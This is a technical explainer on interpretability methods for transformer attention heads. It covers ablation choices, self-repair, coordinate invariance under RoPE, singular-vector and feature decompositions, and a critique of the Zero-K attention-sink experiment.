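Zou and colleagues computed KL divergence separately for each head with everything else held fixed, so it measures only the edit's direct effect on that head. They measured accuracy by rerunning the model with all 32 heads edited, so it reflects the total effect, including the resulting changes in later layers.

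To measure the direct effect on a head's pattern and output, the experimenter stores the queries, keys and values from an ordinary run, zeroes the dimensions in the stored keys, and recomputes the softmax without running the model again. Measuring the total effect requires making the same edit during a run and letting the model finish.

Freezing attention patterns separates the routes by which an ablation affects the model's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pattern-preserving ablation of whole heads. The researchers run the model once and save every attention pattern, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns forced on all heads. Removing the head's output can still change the values in later heads, but not where those heads attend.

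For a key edit, this procedure has to leave the edited head free and freeze the patterns of later heads only. Keys affect the output only through the attention pattern, so forcing the saved pattern on the edited head would undo the edit. Restoring that pattern is still a useful test of the code, since the model's output should then return to its original value, apart from rounding. Under grouped-query attention, the test requires restoring the patterns of all heads that share the edited key.

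The part of the effect that travels through later attention patterns is the total effect minus the effect measured with those patterns frozen. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this subtraction for edits to the residual stream. An experimenter can isolate the direct effect on the logits by also freezing the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward blocks.

Full and pattern-preserving ablation sometimes give similar results. They did in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), which removed single heads from small GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times.

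Freezing is itself an intervention, though, and can need its own control. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) tested whether four later heads carried the effect of an earlier one by removing the earlier head with and without freezing the four, then calculating what fraction of the damage the freezing prevented. The fraction was 0.030, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.064. Freezing four control heads gave −0.041, meaning slightly more damage. Freezing any heads might therefore change the damage by a few per cent.

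### Is zero a fair replacement?

A common objection to zero ablation is that the component may never have output zero during training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of harm from ablation: deletion, which removes information the model was using, and spoofing, which inserts a value that later layers either treat as information about a different input or never received in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, this constant did 11.1 per cent as much harm as zero and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean. By their reasoning, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was due to spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later adopted the technique, finding the constant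 by gradient descent starting from the mean.

This discount doesn't apply when a key dimension is zeroed in every key after RoPE and normalisation, because any other constant would have the same effect. The resulting attention pattern can still be unrealistic, since it may combine tokens in ways that didn't occur in the later layers' inputs during training. Resampling, which copies the dimension's values from another text, keeps the usual amount of variation but also adds random differences between the scores. It therefore tests whether scrambling the dimension matters, while zeroing tests whether the dimension's differences between keys matter.

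The replacement value matters if the edit covers only one key or comes before RoPE. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation of individual units. The correlation between the two losses was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose units averaged close to zero, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages were far from zero. Large key dimensions with a constant part resemble the GPT-2 case.

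The choice of replacement value affects sufficiency tests more than necessity tests. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the components that supported a prediction with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When the researchers kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeros preserve the prediction more often partly because they delete the components that opposed it. Keeping only five of a head's 128 key dimensions could make those five look more sufficient than they are for the same reason, since zeroing the other 123 also deletes their contributions against the sink.

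### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a model often does less damage than it should, because later parts change their behaviour. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text, and measured it as

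$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The measured self-repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token.

Perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation for a removed head came from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, this happened every time under zero ablation and for 91 per cent of tokens under resampling. Zeroing a key dimension moves a head's attention without deleting its output, so normalisation could have the opposite effect. For example, if attention moves away from a sink token with a tiny value vector, the head's output may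 grow.

More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether compensating parts switch on after the damage or were active all along. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task, and removing all three lowers the logit difference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

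Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the intact model already contains counterweights, units that oppose a signal and oppose it less as it weakens. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the true–false signal. They then turned this signal down in steps, until it matched the signal for the opposite statement, and measured how units in later layers responded. Of 81 units, 68 responded linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This is strong evidence against sudden switching in those units, though they tested the larger models on only one task, at one answer position.

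Both kinds of response may exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads contributed more and copy-suppressing heads suppressed less. When the researchers cut only the direct input from the removed heads to the responding ones, the copy-suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads no longer contributed more. The backup heads therefore seem to depend on a wider change in the model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of self-repair in the IOI circuit.

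Self-repair doesn't change the edited head's new attention pattern or output after a key edit, because compensation happens in later layers. Only logits, loss and accuracy can understate the edit's effect. Comparing them with the results of random edits doesn't necessarily correct this. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched to the original three in depth and in damage to the output, and the known backup heads no longer stood out. If the model compensates more for important dimensions than for random ones, these output measures will understate the targeted edit's effect relative to its control.

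### Redundant causes

Redundancy can hide a real cause even when nothing else in the model responds to the edit, as with the earlier sink, whose 10-point lead came equally from two dimensions. To address this for attention heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the sink example, zeroing the second dimension lowers the sink's weight by 0.007 when the first is intact and by 0.49 when the first is already zeroed.

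Within one head, measuring scores alongside weights is an easier way to detect the redundancy. Zeroing either dimension changes the score by its full 5 points, whatever else has been zeroed, so the experimenter doesn't need a second edit. This doesn't help with redundancy between heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model.

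Redundancy also means there may be no single right answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability claims should be treated as statistical claims about causes, and that correcting for multiple tests isn't enough because several explanations often fit the same record of a model's computation. For example, either of two groups of key dimensions might be able to sustain a sink on its own.

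### Effects from directions the model doesn't use

The opposite error is to find a cause where there is none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how activation patching, which copies part of a model's state from one input into a run on another, can lead to this error. In its three-neuron example, one neuron carries the input to the output. Of the other two, one varies but has no connection to the output, and the other is connected but normally dormant. Patching a direction that combines these two has the same effect as patching the first neuron, although neither takes part in the normal computation.

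Removing a direction from keys can also mislead, by creating a difference in attention scores that wasn't there before. Suppose two tokens have keys (4, 3) and (0, 3), and the query is (0, 2). The query is zero in dimension 1, and the keys are equal in dimension 2, so zeroing either dimension leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Removing the direction that points equally along both dimensions changes the keys to (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), and their dot products with the query go from 6 for both to −1 and 3. The edit moves some of the keys' difference in dimension 1 into dimension 2, where the query is nonzero.

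The 2023 paper recommends two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that the model can't read and repeat the patch. An effect that survives is evidence against an illusion. The other is to compare how much the readable and unreadable parts vary across inputs. A nearly constant readable part suggests a dormant pathway.

Other researchers disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation of one case. Tanyel and Ayvaz have since studied the more general question of why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state containing it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction of the final state moved the model's answer 3.0 times as far as patching the entire state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training for the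 largest possible effect selects such parts. When they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

An attention score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each dimension. If a sink's score leads by 10 points, three dimensions may contribute 14 points to that lead while the others contribute −4. Zeroing the three removes 140 per cent of the lead, but this isn't better evidence than removing 100 per cent, because ranking dimensions by effect favours those whose contributions are partly offset by others. Reporting the whole lead next to the chosen dimensions' contribution shows this offset.

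## Whether single dimensions are the right unit

An attention score is exactly a sum over dimensions, but that doesn't make each dimension a meaningful part of the head. A feature can be spread across every dimension, in which case zeroing one dimension removes part of that feature and parts of other features. In some transformers, the choice of coordinates is also arbitrary.

### One head in many coordinate systems

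Take a head without RoPE or query-key normalisation, and any invertible matrix $A$ of the right size. Multiply every key by $A$ and every query by the transpose of its inverse, $A^{-\top}$. Each dot product becomes

$$(A^{-\top}q_i)^\top (A k_j) = q_i^\top A^{-1} A\, k_j = q_i^\top k_j$$

Multiplying a head's keys by an invertible matrix $A$ and its queries by $A^{-\top}$ doesn't change the attention scores, the attention pattern or the head's output. A model with the weights $AW_K$ and $A^{-\top}W_Q$, and any biases changed in the same way, would compute these new keys and queries directly and match the original on every text. The two models have the same loss, so neither the architecture nor the training data favours one set of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, $A$ has 4,096 entries that can vary freely as long as $A$ stays invertible.

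Suppose a two-dimensional head attends to names, and dimension 1 of its keys measures how name-like a token is. The table shows this head in its original coordinates and after each of two changes of coordinates. The first uses a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the second uses one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A's lead is its dot product with the query minus B's, before division by $\sqrt d$.

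| Coordinates | Query | Key A | Key B | A's lead | Lead with dimension 1 zeroed | Lead with dimension 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Turned | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Slanted | (2, −2) | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | −2 | 6 |

The three heads attend identically, but zeroing single dimensions gives a different result for each. In the original coordinates, dimension 1 accounts for the whole lead. In the turned ones, two dimensions seem to contribute unequally to it, and in the slanted ones, one seems to increase it while the other reduces it. Removing the part of each key that lies along the query would reduce the lead to zero in all three.

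Editing directions instead of dimensions solves only part of the problem, because the result can still depend on the coordinates. Removing a direction normally leaves everything perpendicular to it in place, and skewing the coordinates, unlike rotating them, changes which directions are perpendicular.

### What RoPE fixes

With RoPE, the score also depends on a rotation $R_\Delta$ set by the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens. After the change of coordinates, the dot product is

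$$q_i^\top A^{-1} R_\Delta A\, k_j$$

This equals the original for all queries and keys only if $A R_\Delta = R_\Delta A$ at every distance. When all the pairs rotate at different speeds, $A$ can only rotate each pair by a fixed angle and scale it, without mixing pairs. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $d$ free numbers instead of $d^2$, so a 64-dimension head has 64 instead of 4,096. Under grouped-query attention, each shared set of keys has its own $d$ free numbers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the only other change to the queries and keys that preserves a RoPE attention layer's function is reordering its heads.

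The natural unit in a RoPE model is therefore the pair. Its two coordinates are still arbitrary, because rotating the pair by 30 degrees in every query and key wouldn't change any score. The size of a pair in the keys is also arbitrary, because doubling it in the keys and halving it in the queries leaves the scores the same. This is another reason to rank pairs by products of queries and keys rather than by key size alone.

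RoPE leaves little freedom to rotate queries and keys. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates a model's internal coordinates to spread out unusually large numbers before rounding them, but it doesn't rotate queries and keys because the rotations that RoPE allows have "too few parameters to meaningfully suppress outliers". A large pair of dimensions in a RoPE head can't result merely from the choice of coordinates, as a large dimension can in a head without RoPE.

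In practice, the boundaries between slow pairs are weaker. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains that pairs rotating at the same speed can mix freely, and that the proof needs distances long enough to tell different speeds apart. In a 64-dimension head with RoPE's original frequency base of 10,000, the rotations of the two slowest pairs differ by only about 2.5 degrees over 1,000 tokens. Mixing these pairs would hardly change the scores on shorter texts.

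### Dimensions 26 and 58

Dimensions 26 and 58, which supply nearly half of the total contribution in the Qwen2.5-0.5B head, form one rotary pair only if the model uses the usual half-split layout. If it pairs adjacent dimensions instead, they belong to two pairs that rotate at very different speeds. The model's code shows which layout it uses, and its configuration gives the frequency base, which determines the speeds.

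If the layout is half-split and the numbering starts at 0, dimensions 26 and 58 rotate as a pair. They would complete a full turn in about 11,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, and in about 471,000 with a base of 1,000,000, which some newer models use. The speed of rotation matters for an edit made after RoPE. Suppose a query and a key both lie along dimension 26. If both tokens move a quarter turn later in the text, their distance and score stay the same, but both vectors now lie along dimension 58. Zeroing dimension 26 would remove the pair's whole contribution to the score at the original positions and none of it at the later ones. A quarter turn takes about 2,800 tokens with the smaller base and 118,000 with the larger, so in a text of 4,096 tokens the problem is serious only with the smaller base.

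Measuring the two dimensions separately can also exaggerate their importance. If the query has (3, 3) in the pair and the key has (3, −3), the products are 9 and −9. Both dimensions get large contribution scores, although together they add nothing to the attention score. Scoring dimensions $r$ and $u$ as a pair, by the average of $|q_{ir}k_{jr} + q_{iu}k_{ju}|/\sqrt d$, avoids this.

A random control should draw whole pairs, as the targeted edit does. Two dimensions drawn at random from 64 have only a 1 in 63 chance of forming a pair, so nearly every such draw would zero one dimension from each of two pairs, while the targeted edit zeroes both dimensions of one pair. There are only 32 pairs, so an experimenter can test them all, but the smallest possible p-value for a single head is then 1/32, or about 0.03.

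Sun and colleagues found that the five largest dimensions in a representative Qwen head supply a much larger share of the total than in vectors of independent Gaussian numbers. But those vectors have no strong directions, and a strong direction can concentrate the total in a few dimensions even when no coordinate is special. If all the queries and keys lay along a single direction at a random angle to the coordinates, the top five of the 64 dimensions would supply about 36 per cent of the total on average, and the top two about 19 per cent, compared with 8 and 3 per cent under an even split. Dimensions 26 and 58 supply 46 to 49 per cent, well above the 19 per cent expected for the top two, which suggests that the pair really is special.

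A stricter control would multiply all the real queries and keys by the same random rotation matrix after RoPE is applied. This leaves every score unchanged and destroys any alignment with the coordinates, so any loss of concentration would measure that alignment.

### Optimisers and normalisation

RoPE can't explain the uneven contributions in GPT-2 Medium, which doesn't use it. Some of the unevenness could come from a few strong directions at arbitrary angles, as in the calculation above, and the optimiser could also contribute.

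Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's own gradient size. On the first step, a gradient of (5, 0) produces an update proportional to (1, 0), and a gradient of (3, 4) produces one proportional to (1, 1). The second update is about 1.4 times as long, even though the gradients have the same length and differ only by a rotation. Plain gradient descent would give updates of equal length. Adam can therefore treat equivalent coordinate systems differently during training, even if the architecture doesn't, which makes it a plausible but unproven source of special key dimensions. Training the same model with an optimiser whose updates don't depend on how the coordinates are rotated would test this directly.

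Query-key normalisation also restricts which changes of coordinates preserve the attention scores. It divides each key by its overall size. Rotating a key doesn't change that size, but slanting it generally does. Learned gains then multiply each dimension separately. If the two dimensions of a RoPE pair have different gains, the only rotations of that pair that preserve the scores are half turns and quarter turns, and quarter turns also require swapping the gains. In that case, each dimension is well defined between normalisation and RoPE, but RoPE then mixes the two by an amount that depends on position.

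Even a fixed coordinate needn't correspond to a single feature. It may carry half of one and a tenth of another. To find features, researchers have looked for directions in the model's weights, in its queries and keys, and in learned dictionaries.

### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

A head's weights affect its scores only through the product $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$. Changing the coordinates of the keys leaves $\Omega$ the same, because $A$ and its inverse cancel. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into at most $d$ terms, and the score becomes

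$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{r} \sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot x_i)(v_r\cdot x_j)$$

Each term pairs a query-side direction $u_r$ with a key-side direction $v_r$ in the residual stream, and the singular value $\sigma_r$ gives the strength of the match. The $u_r$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_r$. In the key, $v_r$ becomes the direction $W_K v_r$, which usually has nonzero components in all the numbered dimensions.

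*Talking Heads* (2024) used this decomposition to predict from the weights which heads in GPT-2 communicate with later ones. It also traced a three-dimensional subspace that indexes the items in a list. When many items crowd this subspace, the model has trouble copying the right one.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) applied the decomposition to individual scores in GPT-2 small, using 256 prompts for the IOI name-completion task. Each score has up to 64 terms. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, which usually left 20 or fewer, and often only two or three.

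This rule tends to keep few terms, however. For a score of 5 made up of the terms 6, 3, 2, −1, −1 and −4, the rule keeps only the 6, although the 3 and the 2 also raised the score. Applying the same rule in randomly rotated coordinates would show how much of the sparsity comes from the singular vectors and how much from the rule.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give reasons to expect a head's singular vectors to match the features it uses, though a match isn't guaranteed. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that should attend when one feature appears in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the top pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features, and only one singular value was large. In a bigger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head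 had to match 20 pairs of features, and singular vectors aligned with all 20. They also prove that alignment is exact for a single pair if the model's features point evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only slightly.

The larger experiment gave each pair of features a different importance, from 26 down to 7. If two pairs had equal singular values, SVD couldn't separate them, because any rotation within their shared subspace would give an equally valid decomposition. Singular vectors are also perpendicular by definition, so they can't all match features that overlap. In these small models, the features the head used became perpendicular to the others during training.

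Real models also provide causal evidence. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) report that a single head can perform several independent computations, and that intervening along individual singular directions can strengthen or suppress them. Zeroing a numbered dimension would usually disturb several of these computations at once.

### Attention-causal communication

An SVD of the weights gives candidate directions but doesn't show which ones a head uses on a particular prompt. To find those, Franco and Crovella looked for the signals that earlier components write into a token and that make a head attend to it (*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, 2025). Their summary, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those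 components hadn't written to that subspace.

The method first subtracts the average score of the other available tokens from the chosen token's score. This difference is positive whenever the token receives more than an even share of attention. The difference is a sum over singular directions, so the method can select the smallest set of directions that accounts for it. It then splits each direction's contribution among the earlier heads and feed-forward blocks and again selects the smallest sufficient set.

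The difference between a token's score and the average score is only a rough substitute for softmax. Suppose one token scores 10, another scores 9.9, and 98 others score 0. The first token is almost 10 points above the average but receives only about half of the attention. Lowering the scores of the last 98 would increase its lead over the average but barely change its attention weight.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore work with the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, has four steps:

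1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, with one attending to the other.
2. Split each token's residual stream into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Treat the part of each output along each singular direction as a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them one at a time, recomputing softmax after each, until the weight falls below a threshold.

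On the key side, this removes signals from all the tokens that compete for attention, so it accounts for any part of a signal that those tokens share. The traces are much smaller than with the earlier method. On the name-completion task, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M. Most signals use only one singular direction.

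The procedure keeps removing signals until attention falls, so the fall itself isn't evidence. The informative result is how few signals it has to remove, and a fair control would remove candidates in random order until the attention weight reached the same threshold. Franco, Rohr and colleagues also removed some of the selected signals during a run. This often changed performance on the task, although the cosine similarity between the residual streams before and after stayed close to 0.99. A separate language model could describe 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia and 31 per cent in Gemma well enough to tell their strongest examples from random text.

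The directions that matter also depend on the prompt. One GPT-2 head that copies the correct name receives very different signals depending on the order of the names. If the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, but if it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Directions in the key vectors that were chosen using one type of sentence could therefore hardly matter on the other.

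RoPE complicates the method because it makes $\Omega$ vary with the distance between tokens. ACC++ keeps one matrix per head by moving the rotation into the token vectors before the decomposition. The scores are still correct, but each singular direction then corresponds to different directions in the original residual stream at different positions.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues start from a feature that they can already name and find where a head matches it. Their method, from *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), compares keys that match the query on the feature with keys that don't, and keeps other properties the same where possible. If $k^+$ is a matching key and $k^-$ a non-matching one, they compute

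$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}]$$

Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels in $\Delta C$. An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the feature's directions in the queries and in the keys. The feature's number of dimensions is the number of singular values needed for their squares to reach 99 per cent of the total.

To test the result, they swap the feature between two keys. With $P$ as the projection onto the key subspace, $o$ as the token that originally receives attention and $t$ as a randomly chosen target, the new keys are

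$$k_o' = k_o + P(k_t-k_o), \qquad k_t' = k_t + P(k_o-k_t)$$

The swap has an advantage over zeroing when a test edits only some of the keys. Its effect depends only on the difference between the two keys, so a constant that both share doesn't change the result. It also inserts values that occurred in the same text instead of an artificial zero.

The swap changes the lead of $o$ over $t$ by twice as much as removing the subspace from both keys would. Suppose $o$ leads by 20 points and the subspace supplies 12 of them. Removing it leaves a lead of 8, so $o$ keeps nearly all of the attention that the two share. Swapping it puts $t$ ahead by 4, which gives $t$ 98 per cent of that attention. A complete shift of attention after a swap therefore shows only that the subspace supplied more than half of the lead.

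Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task with two known features. Swapping both recovered subspaces moved all the attention to the target, while swapping random subspaces with the same number of dimensions moved much less. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had room for both. When it didn't, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method gave the wrong numbers.

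They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, in which some heads pick out list items that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Each of five categories took up a single direction, so the subspace for all five had five dimensions. In 1,000 test prompts, swapping this subspace moved attention to items from other categories much more than swapping a random five-dimensional subspace did. But it didn't move all the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

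In a second task, the model had to remember which of nine objects was in which box. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. They used the order in which the objects appeared, which took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, which usually took up nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same sizes had a negligible effect.

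These random controls aren't matched for how much they change the keys. Lee and colleagues also found that the order of the objects shows up in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, the directions of greatest variation, so swapping random directions would usually change the keys much less. The results show that these subspaces matter far more than typical ones, but not that they matter more than other subspaces where the keys vary as much.

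The experimenter also has to know which feature to look for, and the head may divide it differently than the experimenter does. In the artificial task, heads often split a feature with several dimensions into independent parts. In a real head, a "category" subspace could similarly be several features that the experimenter grouped together.

### Sparse features for queries and keys

Sparse autoencoders can suggest features without a list prepared in advance. If a query token contains features with strengths $f_a$ and directions $d_a$, and a key token contains features with strengths $g_b$ and directions $e_b$, the score is approximately

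$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\; d_a^\top\,\Omega\, e_b$$

The full sum also includes bias terms and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Each remaining term pairs one query feature with one key feature, and the same feature can appear in many terms.

Kamath and colleagues used this to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary". In the relevant heads, features for "Mary" in the query match features for "the token after Mary" in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms are weak, so at least two independent matches contribute to the same attention, which is another possible source of redundancy.

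They also tested how the model judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend when a property fits an object, and others attend when it doesn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" on the query side reduced attention in the first set of heads, increased it in the second, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Editing a named feature this way tests a much more specific claim than zeroing a key dimension does.

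It's less clear that a few matches between query and key features can explain attention in general. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe preliminary work at Anthropic on learning query and key features together. They allowed each query feature to match only its own key feature and trained the features to reproduce a head's attention pattern. They couldn't reproduce it accurately with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. About 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and these handled induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and reading what followed it. Many were easy to interpret, such as one for surnames. The researchers suspect that single directions are too limited and have started trying features with several dimensions, but they don't rule out a problem with the training.

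### Features spread across heads

The same team found evidence that even a whole head may be too small a unit, a possibility they call attention superposition. They trained a replacement with 100,000 features for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each feature could move between tokens using any weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

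A restricted model will usually do worse than an unrestricted one, so some gap was likely in any case. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a "moderate update" towards superposition. They also trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and one on each layer separately. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error, which suggests that features can span layers too. But both experiments concern the information that heads move, so they don't show how a feature is divided among the keys of different heads.

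If several heads share a feature, zeroing part of one head's keys may have little effect on the model's output even when the feature is very important. A better test would find the corresponding direction in each head's keys and remove all of these directions in the same run. The control should then remove an equally large random direction from each of those heads, because a control in only one head would make the combined edit look stronger than it is.

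## Zeroing the dimensions that make a token an attention sink

Attention sinks are a good case for testing single key dimensions, because one token receives most of a head's attention and its key is nearly the same in every text. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung ran such a test, called Zero-K, on models that answer questions about videos by combining pictures, sound and text.

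### The Zero-K experiment

The researchers first located the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni by looking for massive activations in the residual stream. This usually identifies one token per layer, near the start of the prompt. Its keys are shorter than other keys but point in nearly the same direction as the queries, and a few of their dimensions stand out. Zero-K sets the largest of these dimensions to zero in the sink's key and leaves all other keys unchanged.

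Zeroing one dimension removed most of the attention to the sink across the model's layers. It also lowered accuracy on two sets of video questions, AVUT and DailyOmni. The researchers repeated the accuracy test with the five and ten largest dimensions zeroed, and in a second model, video-SALMONN2+.

| Dimensions zeroed in the sink's key | Qwen2.5-Omni, AVUT | Qwen2.5-Omni, DailyOmni | SALMONN2+, AVUT | SALMONN2+, DailyOmni |
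|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.79 | 54.14 | 56.73 | 51.71 |
| Largest | 61.31 | 48.62 | 51.07 | 37.76 |
| Five largest | 59.94 | 47.28 | 40.16 | 25.98 |
| Ten largest | 58.87 | 45.45 | 37.82 | 25.90 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, zeroing the first dimension causes most of the drop in accuracy. In SALMONN2+, zeroing five dimensions lowers DailyOmni accuracy to about chance on four-option questions. Yoo and colleagues show the change in attention only for Qwen2.5-Omni with one dimension zeroed, so SALMONN2+ may have kept part of its sink until more dimensions were zeroed.

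Zero-K has no random-dimension control in the main text or the appendix. The appendix includes controls for two other edits. The first edit disables the outlier dimensions of the residual stream. Doing this at the sink token cut accuracy on AVHBench, a test of whether models imagine sights or sounds, from 71.6 per cent to zero. Even guessing gets some questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Disabling the same dimensions at a random token that also counts as a sink under a looser criterion left accuracy at 69.9 per cent. This control changes the token but not the dimensions, so it can't show whether the dimensions are special. The other control rotates the outputs of heads towards the value vectors of random tokens and doesn't edit keys.

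### What the result proves without a control

Part of the missing control can be calculated. A head in Qwen2.5-Omni has 128 dimensions, and the sink's score is the sum of their contributions, so zeroing one at random lowers the score by 1/128 of its value on average, or 0.08 points for a score of 10. Zero-K must have lowered it far more. For example, a sink's score has to fall by 4.4 points for its weight to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. But the average could be near zero because large positive and negative contributions cancel, so some other dimensions might matter as much as the largest one. Zeroing each of the 128 in turn would show whether any do, and in the first edited layer this requires only the stored queries and keys.

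*Less is MoE* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different set of dimensions. Masking twelve dimensions it had identified as critical weakened the sink in a language model's middle layers. But none of its controls masked twelve other outliers with similarly large activations, and the paper acknowledges that doing so might have had the same effect.

Zero-K shows that the sink's high score depends on this dimension. But it edits only the sink's key, so it can't show that the dimension sets the sink apart from other tokens. Other keys could well have equally large values in that dimension, since Qwen2.5 models add the same learned bias to every key. The sink's key has a small norm, so that bias could easily account for its largest component.

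The accuracy figures give no further evidence about the dimension, because a key affects the model only through attention scores, and any other edit that lowered the sink's scores by the same amounts would give the same answers. Accuracy may fall because the model uses the sink as a harmless place to put its attention. If a sink's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1, every other token's weight becomes nine times as large. A head whose output was small, because the sink's value vector is small, then has a large output. This explanation is simpler than that of Yoo and colleagues, who interpret the loss of accuracy as a sign that the sink's keys carry meaningful information.

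Training experiments support this explanation. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of GPT-2 with different forms of attention. The outliers that accompany sinks disappeared in only two versions. One had an extra learned key and value that could absorb attention, and the other had a learned factor that scaled each output up or down depending on the text. Adding a fixed or text-dependent vector without scaling the output didn't remove the outliers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a learned gate on each head's output cut the sink ratio from 46.0 to 6.4 per cent with no loss in prediction quality.

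But heads don't all depend equally on the sink. Yoo and colleagues removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time. Removing a head with 88 per cent of its attention on the sink lowered AVHBench accuracy by 2.7 per cent, while removing one with 76 per cent raised it by 1.4 per cent. The accuracy lost under Zero-K may therefore be the net of larger gains and losses in different heads.

### Where the sink's key comes from

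Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how the first token of a text gets its unusual key in Llama-2-7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its heads output its own value vector. Later tokens average several value vectors, which makes their outputs vary less.
2. The second layer's feed-forward block contains a few neurons with exceptionally large weights. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others.
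3. This neuron writes mainly to a few dimensions of the residual stream, including dimension 2533, one of the two where the 2024 study found massive activations.
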